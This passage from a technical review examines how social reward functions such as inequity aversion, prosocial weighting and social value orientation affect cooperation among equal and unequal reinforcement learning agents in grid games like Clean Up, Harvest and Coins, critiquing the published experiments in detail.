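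Adding a social reward to each agent's payoff from each pairing shows part of the effect it would have in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. A prosocial weight a lowers the threshold for p − q from c/b to (c − ab)/(b − ac). If c/b = 1/2, the threshold falls to 1/3 with a = 0.2 and to zero with a = 0.5. The prosocial sum would therefore make cooperation less dependent on a few strong reciprocators.

Inequity aversion lowers the threshold to about 0.29 for an agent that is ahead (with β = 0.2) and raises it to 0.8 for one that is behind (with α = 1). Slow learners, which are forgiving, are often behind in the early stages because they are still cooperating with defectors. With α = 1, such an agent would move towards defection against a steady defector four times as fast as a selfish one, as if its learning rate had quadrupled. Aversion to being behind could thus destroy the reciprocity that slow learning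 preserves. Only a simulation could show whether the effect of β on the agents that are ahead would make up for this.

Comparing rewards while agents are still learning can also be misleading. Suppose an agent with a p and q of 0.5 meets one that always defects. It cooperates half the time and on average loses 0.25 per round, while the defector gains 0.5. The first agent may be just as selfish as the defector and simply slower to learn, but their rewards make it look as if it is making a sacrifice.

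The reverse mistake is possible in a sequential game such as Harvest. Suppose two agents have the same abilities and neither harms the other, but the faster learner already earns 0.5 per step and the slower one 0.2. With the smoothing values from Demir and colleagues, their smoothed rewards approach 4.6 and 1.8. At β = 0.1, the faster agent loses about 0.28 per step, more than half its earnings, because it learned sooner. If α is positive, the slower agent also gains by obstructing the faster one. The rewards would be the same if both agents were equally skilled and the poorer one earned less because it left apples on the trees to regrow.

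Range normalisation could hide the gap without identifying its cause. If 0.2 is the most the slower agent has earned so far, it counts as that agent's maximum, and the two agents appear equal. They would also appear equal if the faster agent were keeping the slower agent's earnings down by taking its apples.

A study of the question could keep payoffs and actions identical and vary the ratio between the agents' learning rates while holding the average rate constant. It would need a control group of selfish agents with the same unequal rates, since Wolfe and Plotkin found that varied rates can raise cooperation without any social reward. It would also need to test pairs and larger groups, several values of α, β and the prosocial weight, and many starting points. It should measure each agent's own reward, before the social term is added, throughout training as well as at the end, because a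 slow learner may catch up.

The researchers could test whether an agent earns little because it learns slowly or because it gives up reward for others by stopping training at intervals and letting each agent act alone. An agent that still earns little probably lacks skill. If an agent earns much more alone, the others' presence is lowering its reward, and the researchers could then check whether it is holding back or the others are exploiting it.

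## Experiments with identical learning agents

In deep reinforcement learning, agents have to learn how to cooperate while they learn whether cooperating increases their reward. Most experiments with social rewards in this setting have used agents with the same rewards, actions and learning method. The results of these experiments are the benchmark for tests with unequal agents.

### Clean Up and Harvest

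Most of this research uses two games. Both are played on a grid, usually by five agents, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the area around it and gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. It can also fire a beam that subtracts 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from its own.

In Clean Up, apples grow in a field, but only while a separate river is fairly clean. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, new waste appears in the river about every second step. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins with the river in this state. To clean the river, an agent has to leave the field, where the others can eat the apples that grow as a result. People face this dilemma too. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) reports that players who cleaned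 more than their group's average collected fewer apples.

Harvest requires restraint instead of work. On each step, an eaten apple has a 5% chance of growing back if at least three others remain nearby, 2% if two remain and 0.5% if only one does. If none remain, it never grows back. An agent that takes the last apple in an area immediately gets a reward of 1, but the whole group loses all later apples from that area.

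### Which aversion helps in which game

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents, some with the penalty for being ahead and others with the penalty for being behind. In Clean Up, when all five had the penalty for being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned the river and the collective return was much higher than among selfish agents. The penalty for being behind did not help. In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. The penalty for being behind worked much better, and one agent with it was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

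In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) list collective returns of 275 in Clean Up and 750 in Harvest for Hughes and colleagues' agents, compared with 89 and 485 for selfish agents. The results for selfish agents come from Jaques and colleagues' own experiments, so the comparison is only approximate.

In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. An agent that is behind gains nothing by cleaning, because this would let the others get further ahead. It can fine them, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

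In Harvest, agents that are ahead have often taken too many apples, so fining them discourages overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent with α = 5 loses 1.25 per step for each unit by which another agent's smoothed reward exceeds its own. Giving up 1 unit of reward to reduce that agent's reward by 50 can therefore be worthwhile. But each fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide, and Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

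They also suggest why the penalty for being ahead does little in Harvest. The penalty grows with the number of cooperators, because a defector is further above the average when more of the others cooperate. Early in training, several agents tend to cooperate in Clean Up but not in Harvest. Because the penalty depends on how many others cooperate, agents with it are also easy to exploit, so the whole group needs it in Clean Up.

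When Hughes and colleagues delayed the social reward, it no longer helped in Clean Up, and in Harvest the penalty had to coincide with the overharvesting to work. A selfish learner has to connect an apple it eats now with a shortage much later. The social reward changes as soon as one agent pulls ahead, which gives an early warning of the shortage. This warning is reliable only if no agent is ahead for other reasons, such as more valuable apples.

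### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they differ in how much they care about others. They trained populations of 30 agents on Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches, and drew five agents from a population for each episode. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target angle (0°, 45° or 90°). In mixed populations, the angles varied around a mean. The table shows average collective returns and equality scores, where 1 means all agents earned the same and 0 means one agent earned everything.

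| Target angles | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Giving agents a target of equal rewards did little to increase cooperation. In HarvestPatch, populations in which every agent had this target (45°) earned almost perfectly equal rewards, but only slightly more than selfish populations. Agents that all overharvest at the same rate earn equal rewards, so they already meet the target.

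At 90°, each agent is trained towards an outcome in which the others get all the reward and it gets none, which cannot happen for every agent at once. Most agents worked for the others, while a few specialised in eating the apples. The total reward was high, but most agents got little of it.

The prosocial sum can have the same result. Jaques and colleagues got the highest collective returns with a prosocial weight of 0.85, but in every Clean Up setting they found with a collective return above 20, at least one agent earned nothing. In a more recent test by Mohamed and colleagues, agents that learned from one another's true rewards collected about 1,900 apples in Clean Up, but the poorest agent got none.

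Giving more weight to others' rewards can reduce the collective return. In *SocialJax*, a faster set of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report a collective return of 1,780 in Clean Up with a prosocial weight of 0.5, but only 970 with a weight of 1. They suggest that when everybody's rewards count equally, an agent has trouble learning which of its actions helped, and can benefit from the others' work without contributing. In their open version of Harvest, a weight of 1 was best.

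McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up). But they trained no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the higher returns could be due to the average angle rather than diversity. At 45°, the only mean angle the two kinds of population shared, both failed in Clean Up, and the difference in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between mixed populations. Among mixed populations, a wider spread of angles slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up.

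Uniform populations can also cooperate at intermediate angles. In Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, agents with a target of 67.5° had a collective return of 1,060, compared with 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. These are totals, so it is unclear whether the agents avoided the inequality that McKee and colleagues found at 90°.

Within mixed populations, the target angle did affect behaviour. McKee and colleagues examined one successful population in each game, both with a mean target of 75°. In Clean Up, an agent with a target 10° higher removed about 17 more units of pollution per episode. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and tended to earn less than the others. Since all these agents had the same abilities, a low return could reflect generosity rather than weakness.

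*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to grid versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, two agents collect cooperative and defecting tokens and receive payoffs that depend on the mix each holds when they meet. The four agents in each population had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The reward was r · cos θ + m · sin θ, where r is the agent's own reward and m is the others' average, rather than one that penalised distance from a target. This is equivalent to a prosocial weight of tan θ, so the weights were about −0.27, 0, 1.7 and 3.7.

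As expected, agents with higher angles collected more cooperative tokens, whereas four selfish agents all behaved alike. Madhushani and colleagues then trained a selfish newcomer with each population and tested it with unfamiliar partners. In Stag Hunt, the newcomer trained with the mixed population learned to cooperate mainly with cooperators and scored slightly higher than the one trained with the selfish population (0.88 against 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1). It scored lower in Chicken (0.70 against 0.75) and in the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.74 against 0.78), where it learned always to defect.

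Game theory explains the failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds for the prosocial weight are 1/4 and 2/3. None of the four agents had a weight between these values, so none had a reason to reciprocate, and the newcomer never learned that defection could provoke a response. The study measured diversity of behaviour and success with new partners, but not whether diverse groups share rewards more equally.

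Researchers can also use prompts to give agents different preferences. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used the language model GPT-6-Luna to play two games, one a version of Clean Up, with prompts that differed only in whether they told an agent to care about the whole group or only its own score. Both games met the conditions for a sequential social dilemma.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism raised the total in these experiments but often left it in few hands, while a target of equality could be met without cooperation. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two. With two agents, the utility of agent i is

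Uᵢ = [(1 − k) · Gᵢ^ρ + k · Gⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where k is the weight on the other agent and G is an agent's return from the current step onwards, with later rewards discounted. (A separate term handles negative returns.) Because the formula compares future returns rather than smoothed past rewards, an agent that will eat soon does not look poor merely because it has not eaten yet.

The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, controls the concern for fairness. If ρ = 1, the formula is a prosocial sum. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes a weighted geometric mean, which leads to the same choices as the logarithms used by Xu and colleagues. With very negative values, only the smaller return counts. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the point at which agents ignore inequality, but by their formula that point is ρ = 1.)

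Suppose k = 0.7 and the two agents have 10 apples to divide. With ρ = 1, giving all the apples to the other agent is worth 7 and an equal split is worth 5, so the agent prefers to have nothing. With ρ = 0.2, the equal split is still worth 5, but giving everything away is worth 1.7 and keeping everything is worth 0.02. The best division for this agent is now about 2.6 apples for itself and 7.4 for the other, so it still favors the other agent but prefers that both have some.

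Wei and colleagues tested these values in a two-agent version of Clean Up in which each attempt to clean had a 50% chance of failing. They ran each method ten times. The table gives the number of runs in which both agents cleaned regularly, the collective reward per step, and equality.

| Reward | Runs in which both cleaned | Collective reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
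| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

When agents maximised the average reward, one always cleaned while the other ate. With the combined utility, both cleaned, and they collected more apples per cleaning action. The advantage was smaller when cleaning always worked, with both agents cleaning in six of ten runs.

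As Wei and colleagues raised the altruism parameter k, the agents cleaned more, but at very high values equality fell sharply. Lowering the fairness parameter ρ did not change the total amount of cleaning much, but the agents divided both the work and the apples more equally.

In two-agent Harvest, agents using the combined utility earned 0.72 per step, against 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones, but this comparison used a single random seed. Equality was at least 0.88 with every method, so there was little unfairness to correct. With five agents, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference.

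Inequity aversion helped much less here than in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, and in Harvest it did worse than selfishness. The studies differ in group size and learning method, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Still, inequity aversion cannot be assumed to work well even among equal agents, so a poor result with unequal agents needs a comparison with equal agents in the same setup.

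The combined formula might be less sensitive to differences in payoff scale than a plain sum. If one agent's rewards triple, its term in the sum triples when ρ = 1 but grows by only about 25% when ρ = 0.2. Wei and colleagues did not test this because their agents were identical, and they note that games with unequal payoffs would need different settings.

### Equality built into the experiments

All these social rewards are calculated using the other agents' rewards. Hughes and colleagues' agents could also observe everybody's smoothed reward at every step. An apple was worth 1 to each agent, so their rewards were comparable. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens when agents have to guess one another's rewards, as in Mohamed and colleagues' work, or when the same reward value represents a different achievement for each agent.

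Even identical agents can become unequal if one of them fails to learn. Jaques and colleagues found that such a failure raised the collective return in Harvest, because one fewer agent was depleting the apples. They excluded these runs and report that Hughes and colleagues did the same. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of cooperation, since the restraint was accidental, but it also removes the cases in which agents differed most in skill. Such differences cannot arise in Guo and colleagues' main experiments with selfish and fully shared rewards, because all agents use the same neural network.

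Hughes and colleagues included some inequality in three small games used to check whether their agents behaved like people in laboratory experiments. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the left room started with twice as many apples as the right, and the agent on the left could add apples to the other room without losing any of its own. Agents with the penalty for being ahead did so significantly more often than selfish agents. In another game with the same unequal start, the agent on the right could remove all the remaining apples from the richer agent's room. Agents with the penalty for being behind pressed this button, although they gained no apples and the richer agent had done nothing to harm them.

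## Experiments with unequal learning agents in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on social rewards among unequal learning agents. They built unequal versions of two games and trained agents with no social reward, with standard inequity aversion or social value orientation, and with versions of each corrected for inequality. The corrected rewards produced more cooperation, or produced it sooner, in every game. However, the correction combines three changes, and the experiments do not show how much each contributed.

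### Four unequal games

In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent share a grid on which red and blue coins appear, at most one at a time. In the equal version, an agent gets 1 for any coin it collects, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent cooperates by collecting only coins of its own colour.

When rewards are unequal, one agent gets 1.5 per coin and the other gets 0.5. The high-reward agent loses 3 when the other takes a coin of its colour, and the low-reward agent loses 1. The table shows what each agent would earn if 100 coins appeared, half of each colour, and the agents shared equally any coins that both were willing to take.

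| Behaviour | High-reward agent earns | Low-reward agent earns | Position in the agent's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes every coin, the other only its own | 112.5 | 37.5 | 1 |
| Both take only their own | 75 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Both take every coin | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| It takes only its own, the other every coin | −37.5 | −12.5 | 0 |

The positions in the last column are the same as for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, so this simplified Coins is a Prisoner's Dilemma with each agent's payoffs on a different scale. If the high-reward agent exploits the low-reward one, they earn 100 in total, the same as when both cooperate. Readers therefore couldn't detect the exploitation from the total alone, but Demir and colleagues report results separately for each type of agent.

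In the other unequal version of Coins, when an agent takes the other agent's coin, only coins of the taker's colour appear for the next 25 steps. Rewards and losses are the same as in the equal version.

In these experiments, Harvest has ten agents, and the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. An agent cooperates by not firing the beam and by leaving apples alone where few remain. In one unequal version, five agents get 0.5 per apple and five get 1.5. In the other, every apple is worth 1, but five agents have a wider beam.

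Demir and colleagues checked that each version was still a dilemma. They forced some agents to cooperate by blocking their uncooperative actions, varied the number of these agents, and compared the returns of cooperators and defectors of each type. In all four versions, defectors of both types earned more than cooperators on average over five experiments of ten episodes each.

### How the agents learned

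Each agent was an independent Q-learner with its own neural network. Training lasted five million steps, in episodes of 500 steps in Coins and 1,000 in Harvest. Demir and colleagues ran ten trials of each method and published the results as learning curves with 95% intervals. They give no table of final values, so readers have to estimate the size of most effects from the curves.

The researchers searched for the best settings for the standard social rewards and checked that these worked among equal agents. In Harvest with equal agents, both social rewards did better than selfishness. In Coins with equal agents, social value orientation, even at its best settings, did worse than inequity aversion. This makes it hard to attribute its weak results in unequal Coins to inequality.

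### Coins with the standard social rewards

Selfish agents with unequal rewards took coins of both colours, and their returns fell to about zero, as expected from the table above. Social value orientation improved on this only slightly. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but it was less effective at restraining the high-reward agent.

The formula suggests why. The penalty for being ahead had a weight of β = 0.1 and, as before, each unit of reward adds about 9.2 in total to an agent's smoothed reward. Suppose two agents are level and one takes the other's coin. Ignoring discounting and later rewards, its gain and penalty are as follows:

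| Agent taking the coin | Gain | Gap it opens | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the equal game | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| High-reward agent | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Low-reward agent | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The high-reward agent gains the most by defecting but receives the smallest penalty, because its victim loses only 1. Raising β for both agents would not be a good solution, because above about 0.11 an agent that is level with the other would lose by collecting even its own coins.

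In the version where one agent can change which coins appear, selfish agents again took every coin. The agent with this power earned less than the other. After it took a coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for a while, and the other agent collected most of them, reducing the first agent's reward by 2 each time. Inequity-averse agents again did better than selfish ones.

### Harvest with the standard social rewards

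With unequal apple rewards, selfish agents depleted the apples and fought, and the low-reward agents fired the beam more than the others. This difference is surprising, because dividing all of a selfish agent's rewards by three does not change its best policy. It presumably arose from how the agents learned. Reward size can affect how quickly a neural network learns, so this version of Harvest may also contain an unintended difference in learning speed.

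With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples, and their harvest lasted longer. This improved the sustainability score only because half the group had stopped collecting apples. Jaques and colleagues had seen a similar effect in Harvest when an agent failed to learn.

The heavy penalty for being behind cannot fully explain the standstill, as Demir and colleagues suggest it does, because an agent that stands still falls further behind. Suppose each high-reward agent eats an apple every ten steps. With α = 3, a low-reward agent that eats equally often loses about 1.5 per step for being behind them, while one that stands still and eats nothing loses about 2.3. For the agent standing still, eating an apple would be worth about 8.1, nearly all of it from a smaller penalty, and removing a high-reward agent for 25 steps would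 be worth about 11.5.

Standing still is therefore far from the best policy under this reward. The low-reward agents may have failed to learn a better one. Most of their reward depended on what the high-reward agents did, which would make it hard to detect the effect of their own actions.

Game theory predicted that poorer agents would attack richer ones, and this seems to have happened with social value orientation. Both types fired at others equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them.

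The formula gives the low-reward agents a reason to do so. If all ten agents eat at the same rate, a low-reward agent is about 20° from its target of 45°. Removing one high-reward agent brings it about 4° closer, while removing another low-reward agent brings it only about 1° closer. High-reward agents have no such reason, because they move further from their own target when the others earn less.

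However, the evidence for targeting is indirect. High-reward agents could also have spent more time out of the game because they fired at one another or stood in more exposed places. Counting how often each type hit each other type would settle the question.

In the version with unequal beams, selfish agents again fought, and those with the wider beam fought more effectively. Inequity-averse agents earned higher returns, fought less and kept the harvest going longer than selfish agents, but inequity aversion widened the gap between agents with wider and narrower beams. Inequity aversion clearly failed one type of agent only in Harvest with unequal apple rewards. In the other three unequal games it helped, though less than it might have.

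### Comparing each agent with its own range

The first part of the correction is range normalisation. Demir and colleagues apply it to each agent's smoothed reward e, using the lowest and highest values that e has had so far:

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

They illustrate the idea with the two prisoners, whose sentences both have a range of three years.

| Choices of i and j | Sentences of i and j | Normalised rewards of i and j |
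|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| i cooperates, j defects | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| i defects, j cooperates | 0, 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 2, 7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The five extra years no longer make j look worse off when both cooperate. If j defects on i, j now appears better off than i, although j's sentence is still two years longer.

Normalisation also makes the angles used in social value orientation unambiguous when some rewards are negative. Normalised values lie between 0 and 1, so the angle always lies between 0° and 90°.

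Demir and colleagues normalise rewards only inside the social term. The agent's own reward, to which they add that term, keeps its original scale.

### Different weights for different agents

The second part is an agent-specific weight φ, which multiplies α and β in inequity aversion and w in social value orientation, so doubling φ doubles the strength of the agent's social reward. Demir and colleagues set these weights by hand before training. They argue that agents with more power over the environment should meet a stricter standard of social responsibility.

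### Passing on what agents have seen

The standard methods give every agent access to everyone's smoothed reward at every step. The third part of the correction replaces this with estimates. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's normalised reward, along with the time at which somebody last observed it. At each step, an agent does the following:

1. For every agent out of view, it asks which of the agents in view has the most recent estimate, and copies that estimate and its time.
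2. It updates its own smoothed reward, its lowest and highest values so far, and its normalised reward.
3. For every agent in view, it records that agent's current normalised reward and the current time.

The agent then uses these estimates to calculate its social reward. Information about a distant agent can reach it through several others. In Harvest, where an agent sees only an 11-by-11-square area, the average age of the estimates soon became low.

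The method reduces the information an agent needs, but agents in view must still reveal how well they are doing. As printed, the procedure can also replace a recent estimate with an older one. Suppose agent A saw agent B one step ago and now sees only agent C, whose information about B is 50 steps old. A will copy C's estimate, because the procedure's first step compares only the estimates of the agents in view, not A's own.

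### Results with the correction

The table summarises how the corrected rewards compared with the standard ones.

| Game | Corrected inequity aversion | Corrected social value orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Both agents took only their own coins, and learned to do so sooner | Agents took mainly their own coins and earned more |
| Coins, one agent changes which coins appear | Agents reached full cooperation much sooner | Agents cooperated more |
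| Harvest, unequal rewards | Low-reward agents took part again, and there was less fighting | High-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game, and the harvest lasted longer |
| Harvest, unequal beams | There was less fighting, and the gap between types closed | Agents of the two types behaved more alike |

These results show that the failures were not inevitable, since learners with the same unequal rewards and actions cooperated when they had a different social reward. But a designer who wants to use the method needs to know which part of it produced the cooperation.

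### Three changes at once

Demir and colleagues tested all three changes together and none of them alone, so their results don't directly show which ones helped. In Coins, however, each agent can see the whole grid and always has current information about the other. The improvement there must therefore come from normalisation, the weights or both.

In Harvest with unequal beams, the range of smoothed rewards did not clearly differ between the two types of agent. Normalisation therefore divided every agent's reward by roughly the same number, so it cannot have helped by correcting for unequal ranges. The improvement probably came from the different weights or from a change in the overall strength of the social reward.

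That overall strength is a problem for every comparison in the study, because the weights do more than make one agent's social reward stronger than another's. With inequity aversion, the standard agent has a φ of 13.5 in the version of Coins where the other agent can change which coins appear. Much of this may make up for normalisation, which shrinks the gaps between agents. If an agent's smoothed rewards have a range of 4, for example, normalisation divides its reward by 4, and φ = 4 restores the original strength. Demir and colleagues plot the average ranges, but they do not report matching the overall strength of the corrected social reward to that of the standard one. A difference in strength could therefore account for some of the improvement.

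The methods were also tuned unequally. Demir and colleagues selected φ "based on the environment and the degree of asymmetry". The standard methods had settings that worked among equal agents, and the paper does not report adjusting them for each kind of inequality. An advantage for the corrected methods could therefore partly reflect extra tuning for the test games.

A fairer comparison would test normalisation alone, weights alone and both together, tuning the overall strength equally carefully each time. In Harvest, it would also test each of these with and without full information. No Harvest agents had normalised comparisons, the new weights and full information at the same time, so the existing experiments cannot show that local estimates work as well as full information in that game.

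### What the weights do

The weights themselves offer a clue to how the correction works. The table lists the values from the appendix.

| Game | Agents | φ, inequity aversion | φ, social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Low-reward, high-reward | 4, 12 | 2, 6 |
| Coins, one agent changes which coins appear | Standard, agent with this power | 13.5, 8 | 4.5, 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Low-reward, high-reward | 4, 6 | 1, 1.5 |
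| Harvest, unequal beams | Standard, wider beam | 4, 6 | 1, 1.5 |

Demir and colleagues do not explain the individual values, so this is an interpretation of the published settings. They normalise the comparison but not the agent's own reward. In the simplified version of Coins, defecting on a cooperator gains the high-reward agent 37.5 and the low-reward agent 12.5, but after normalisation each is ahead by 1. To outweigh the gain, the high-reward agent's penalty must therefore be three times as large as the low-reward agent's.

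More generally, if T and S are the ends of both agents' ranges, cooperation is a best reply to a cooperator when the agent's β, including φ, is at least T − R, the temptation to defect measured in the agent's own units. Agents whose payoffs differ by a fixed amount therefore don't need different weights. Both prisoners gain one year by defecting, so each needs a β of at least 1. If the payoffs differ in scale, the required weights differ in the same ratio. Equal weights would have been enough in both cases if Demir and colleagues had also normalised the agents' own rewards.

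In Coins with unequal rewards, the weights for both social rewards have exactly the required ratio of 3 to 1. With inequity aversion, these weights convert the other agent's reward into one's own units, so the low-reward agent's loss of 1 counts as 3 to the high-reward agent. At the original overall strength, the high-reward agent would gain 1.5 from taking a coin and receive a penalty of about 4.1 instead of 2.3. The penalty would then be 2.75 times the gain, as it is between equals and for the low-reward agent.

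On this interpretation, the larger weight holds both agents to the same standard, rather than the stricter standard that Demir and colleagues intend for the high-reward agent. It would be needed because the normalisation is incomplete.

In Harvest with unequal rewards, payoffs again differ by a factor of three, but the weights differ by a factor of only 1.5. The high-reward agent's social reward is therefore half as strong, relative to its payoffs, as the low-reward agent's. Cooperation still improved, so either the exact ratio matters little in this game or much of the improvement came from something else.

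The agent that can change which coins appear has a lower weight than the standard agent (8 versus 13.5 with inequity aversion, and 1.5 versus 4.5 with social value orientation). This contradicts the principle that more powerful agents should have higher weights. Its smoothed reward also had a wider range than the standard agent's, which would be another reason for a higher weight. One possible explanation is that its power backfires when the other agent also defects, as it did among selfish agents, so a weaker social reward is enough to restrain it. However, no one could have known this before running the experiment.

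A designer who knows the payoffs can work out suitable weights when they differ in scale. The method is harder to use when agents differ in the effects of their actions, because the study gives no way to convert that difference into a weight. Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the weights during training, but they have not tested this.

### A range learned from experience

The prisoners' ranges in the example come from the full table of payoffs. A learning agent has only the rewards it has received, so its range depends on what it and the others have tried.

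Suppose two agents in the simplified version of Coins cooperate fully, and both have been exploited in the past. One has also exploited the other, so it has experienced the full range of rewards, and cooperation puts it at 0.75 of that range. The other has never taken a coin of the wrong colour, so mutual cooperation is the best outcome it has experienced and puts it at 1. The agent that has never defected therefore appears to be ahead, and β penalises it.

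This may have mattered little in these experiments, because the agents chose 80% of their actions at random at the start of training. Most would have experienced both good and bad outcomes early on, and Demir and colleagues report that the ranges soon settled. It could matter more when agents explore less, join a group late or learn at different speeds.

The formula also does not specify whether the lowest and highest values carry over between episodes. If they do, a single lucky streak can make an agent look poor for the rest of training. An agent with a range of 0 to 5 and a smoothed reward of 4 is at 0.8, but after one peak of 10, the same reward would put it at only 0.4. If the values reset each episode, the first apple an agent eats puts it at 1, however little the apple is worth.

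A further problem affects the case that motivates the method. Demir and colleagues start every agent's smoothed reward at zero and count that zero when finding its highest and lowest values. Suppose the two prisoners play their game at every step, long enough to experience each outcome for a while. Prisoner i's smoothed reward then ranges from 0 down to the level for three years per step. Prisoner j's ranges from 0 down to the level for eight years per step, although j never receives less than five years. When both cooperate, i's normalized reward settles at (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67 and j's at (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25.

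Prisoner j therefore still looks worse off even though both prisoners are cooperating. The normalisation used in training would remove only part of a fixed difference in payoffs. Leaving out the first steps of each episode would largely solve the problem.

None of the four experiments would have revealed this, because none adds a constant to one agent's rewards. In Harvest, no reward is negative and the lowest value is zero for every agent, so normalisation amounts to dividing by the highest value. This removes a difference of scale as long as both types of agent have eaten equally fast at their peak. The logarithms that Xu and colleagues use would do the same without any record of past rewards, but they would not work in Coins, where rewards can be negative.

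### How far the results extend

The experiments test only one level of reward inequality, 3 to 1, which Demir and colleagues chose to make the effects visible without destabilising training. In the prison game, inequity aversion worked with a small gap and failed with a larger one, so the results here probably depend on the degree of inequality too. Both versions of Harvest also divide the group in half. A single high-reward agent among nine others would face different comparisons.

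Demir and colleagues did not test a prosocial sum, which would have been a useful alternative in Harvest. It never gives the poorer agent a reason to do harm, and such harm seems to have occurred in that game. However, when agents' payoffs differ by a factor of three, a prosocial sum requires the richer agent's weight to be nine times the poorer agent's.

No later study appears to have repeated these experiments or tested the three changes separately. Mohamed and colleagues cite the work but use neither range normalisation nor agent-specific weights.

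Some independent evidence suggests that fixed social weights are sensitive to the size of payoffs. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs and with rescaled ones. Inequity aversion did not produce cooperation with either set of payoffs. A method in which agents learn how much to reward each other worked well with the original payoffs but less well with the rescaled ones, although the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

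Altmann and colleagues propose that agents instead exchange the differences between their rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward and sends back the result, which changes the rewards of both. Suppose two prisoners have no criminal record and one defects on the other, so that the defector's reward is 0 and the victim's is −3. If the victim has averaged −3 and only the defector sends its reward, the victim replies with −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0, so the defector no longer gains by exploiting the victim.

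The penalty grows and shrinks with the payoffs, so nobody has to choose a weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using this method kept cooperating after the payoffs changed. But Altmann and colleagues changed all agents' payoffs in the same way, and their method still compares raw rewards. If one prisoner had a criminal record, the exchange would take reward from the other even when both cooperated. It is not known whether unequal agents would still learn to cooperate under this rule.

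## Experiments with other corrections: hidden rewards, different valuations and unequal skill

Range normalisation and agent-specific weights both require agents to reveal how well they are doing. Mohamed and colleagues tried to avoid this. In their experiments, no agent sees another's reward, so each judges how well the others are doing by the reward it would have received in their place. Other researchers have given the whole group a fairer objective, or rewarded unequal agents from outside the group. Only two of these experiments used agents that were really unequal, and each tested a single kind of inequality.

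### Judging others by one's own rewards

During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of all the others, but only its own reward. From its own experience, it learns a reward model that predicts reward from an agent's observation, action and next observation. It then applies this model to the other agents' steps. In Clean Up, for instance, an agent learns that eating an apple earns a reward of 1, then credits 1 to every agent that eats one. These estimates approximate the true rewards if the same events earn every agent the same reward. The agent adds up the estimates into a smoothed reward for each of the others and uses these smoothed rewards in an ordinary social reward.

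Smoothed rewards cover only the past, so an agent that has been cleaning the river looks poor even if it is about to eat. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead. Each agent already has a second network, called a critic, that predicts how much reward it can still expect from its current position. The agent applies its own critic to the other agent's position and adds the prediction to the other's smoothed reward.

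The critic's main job is to guide learning. The agents use a common method called PPO, which compares what followed an action with the critic's prediction and makes the action more likely if the result was better. The difference between result and prediction is called the advantage. A social preference can enter this process in two places:

- With a self-referenced reward, the agent adds the social term to its own reward, as in the experiments described so far.
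- With a self-referenced advantage, the agent's reward stays as it is. The agent uses its own critic to score how well each of the others' steps went, and mixes these scores into its own advantage. An action then becomes more likely if the others did well when the agent took it.

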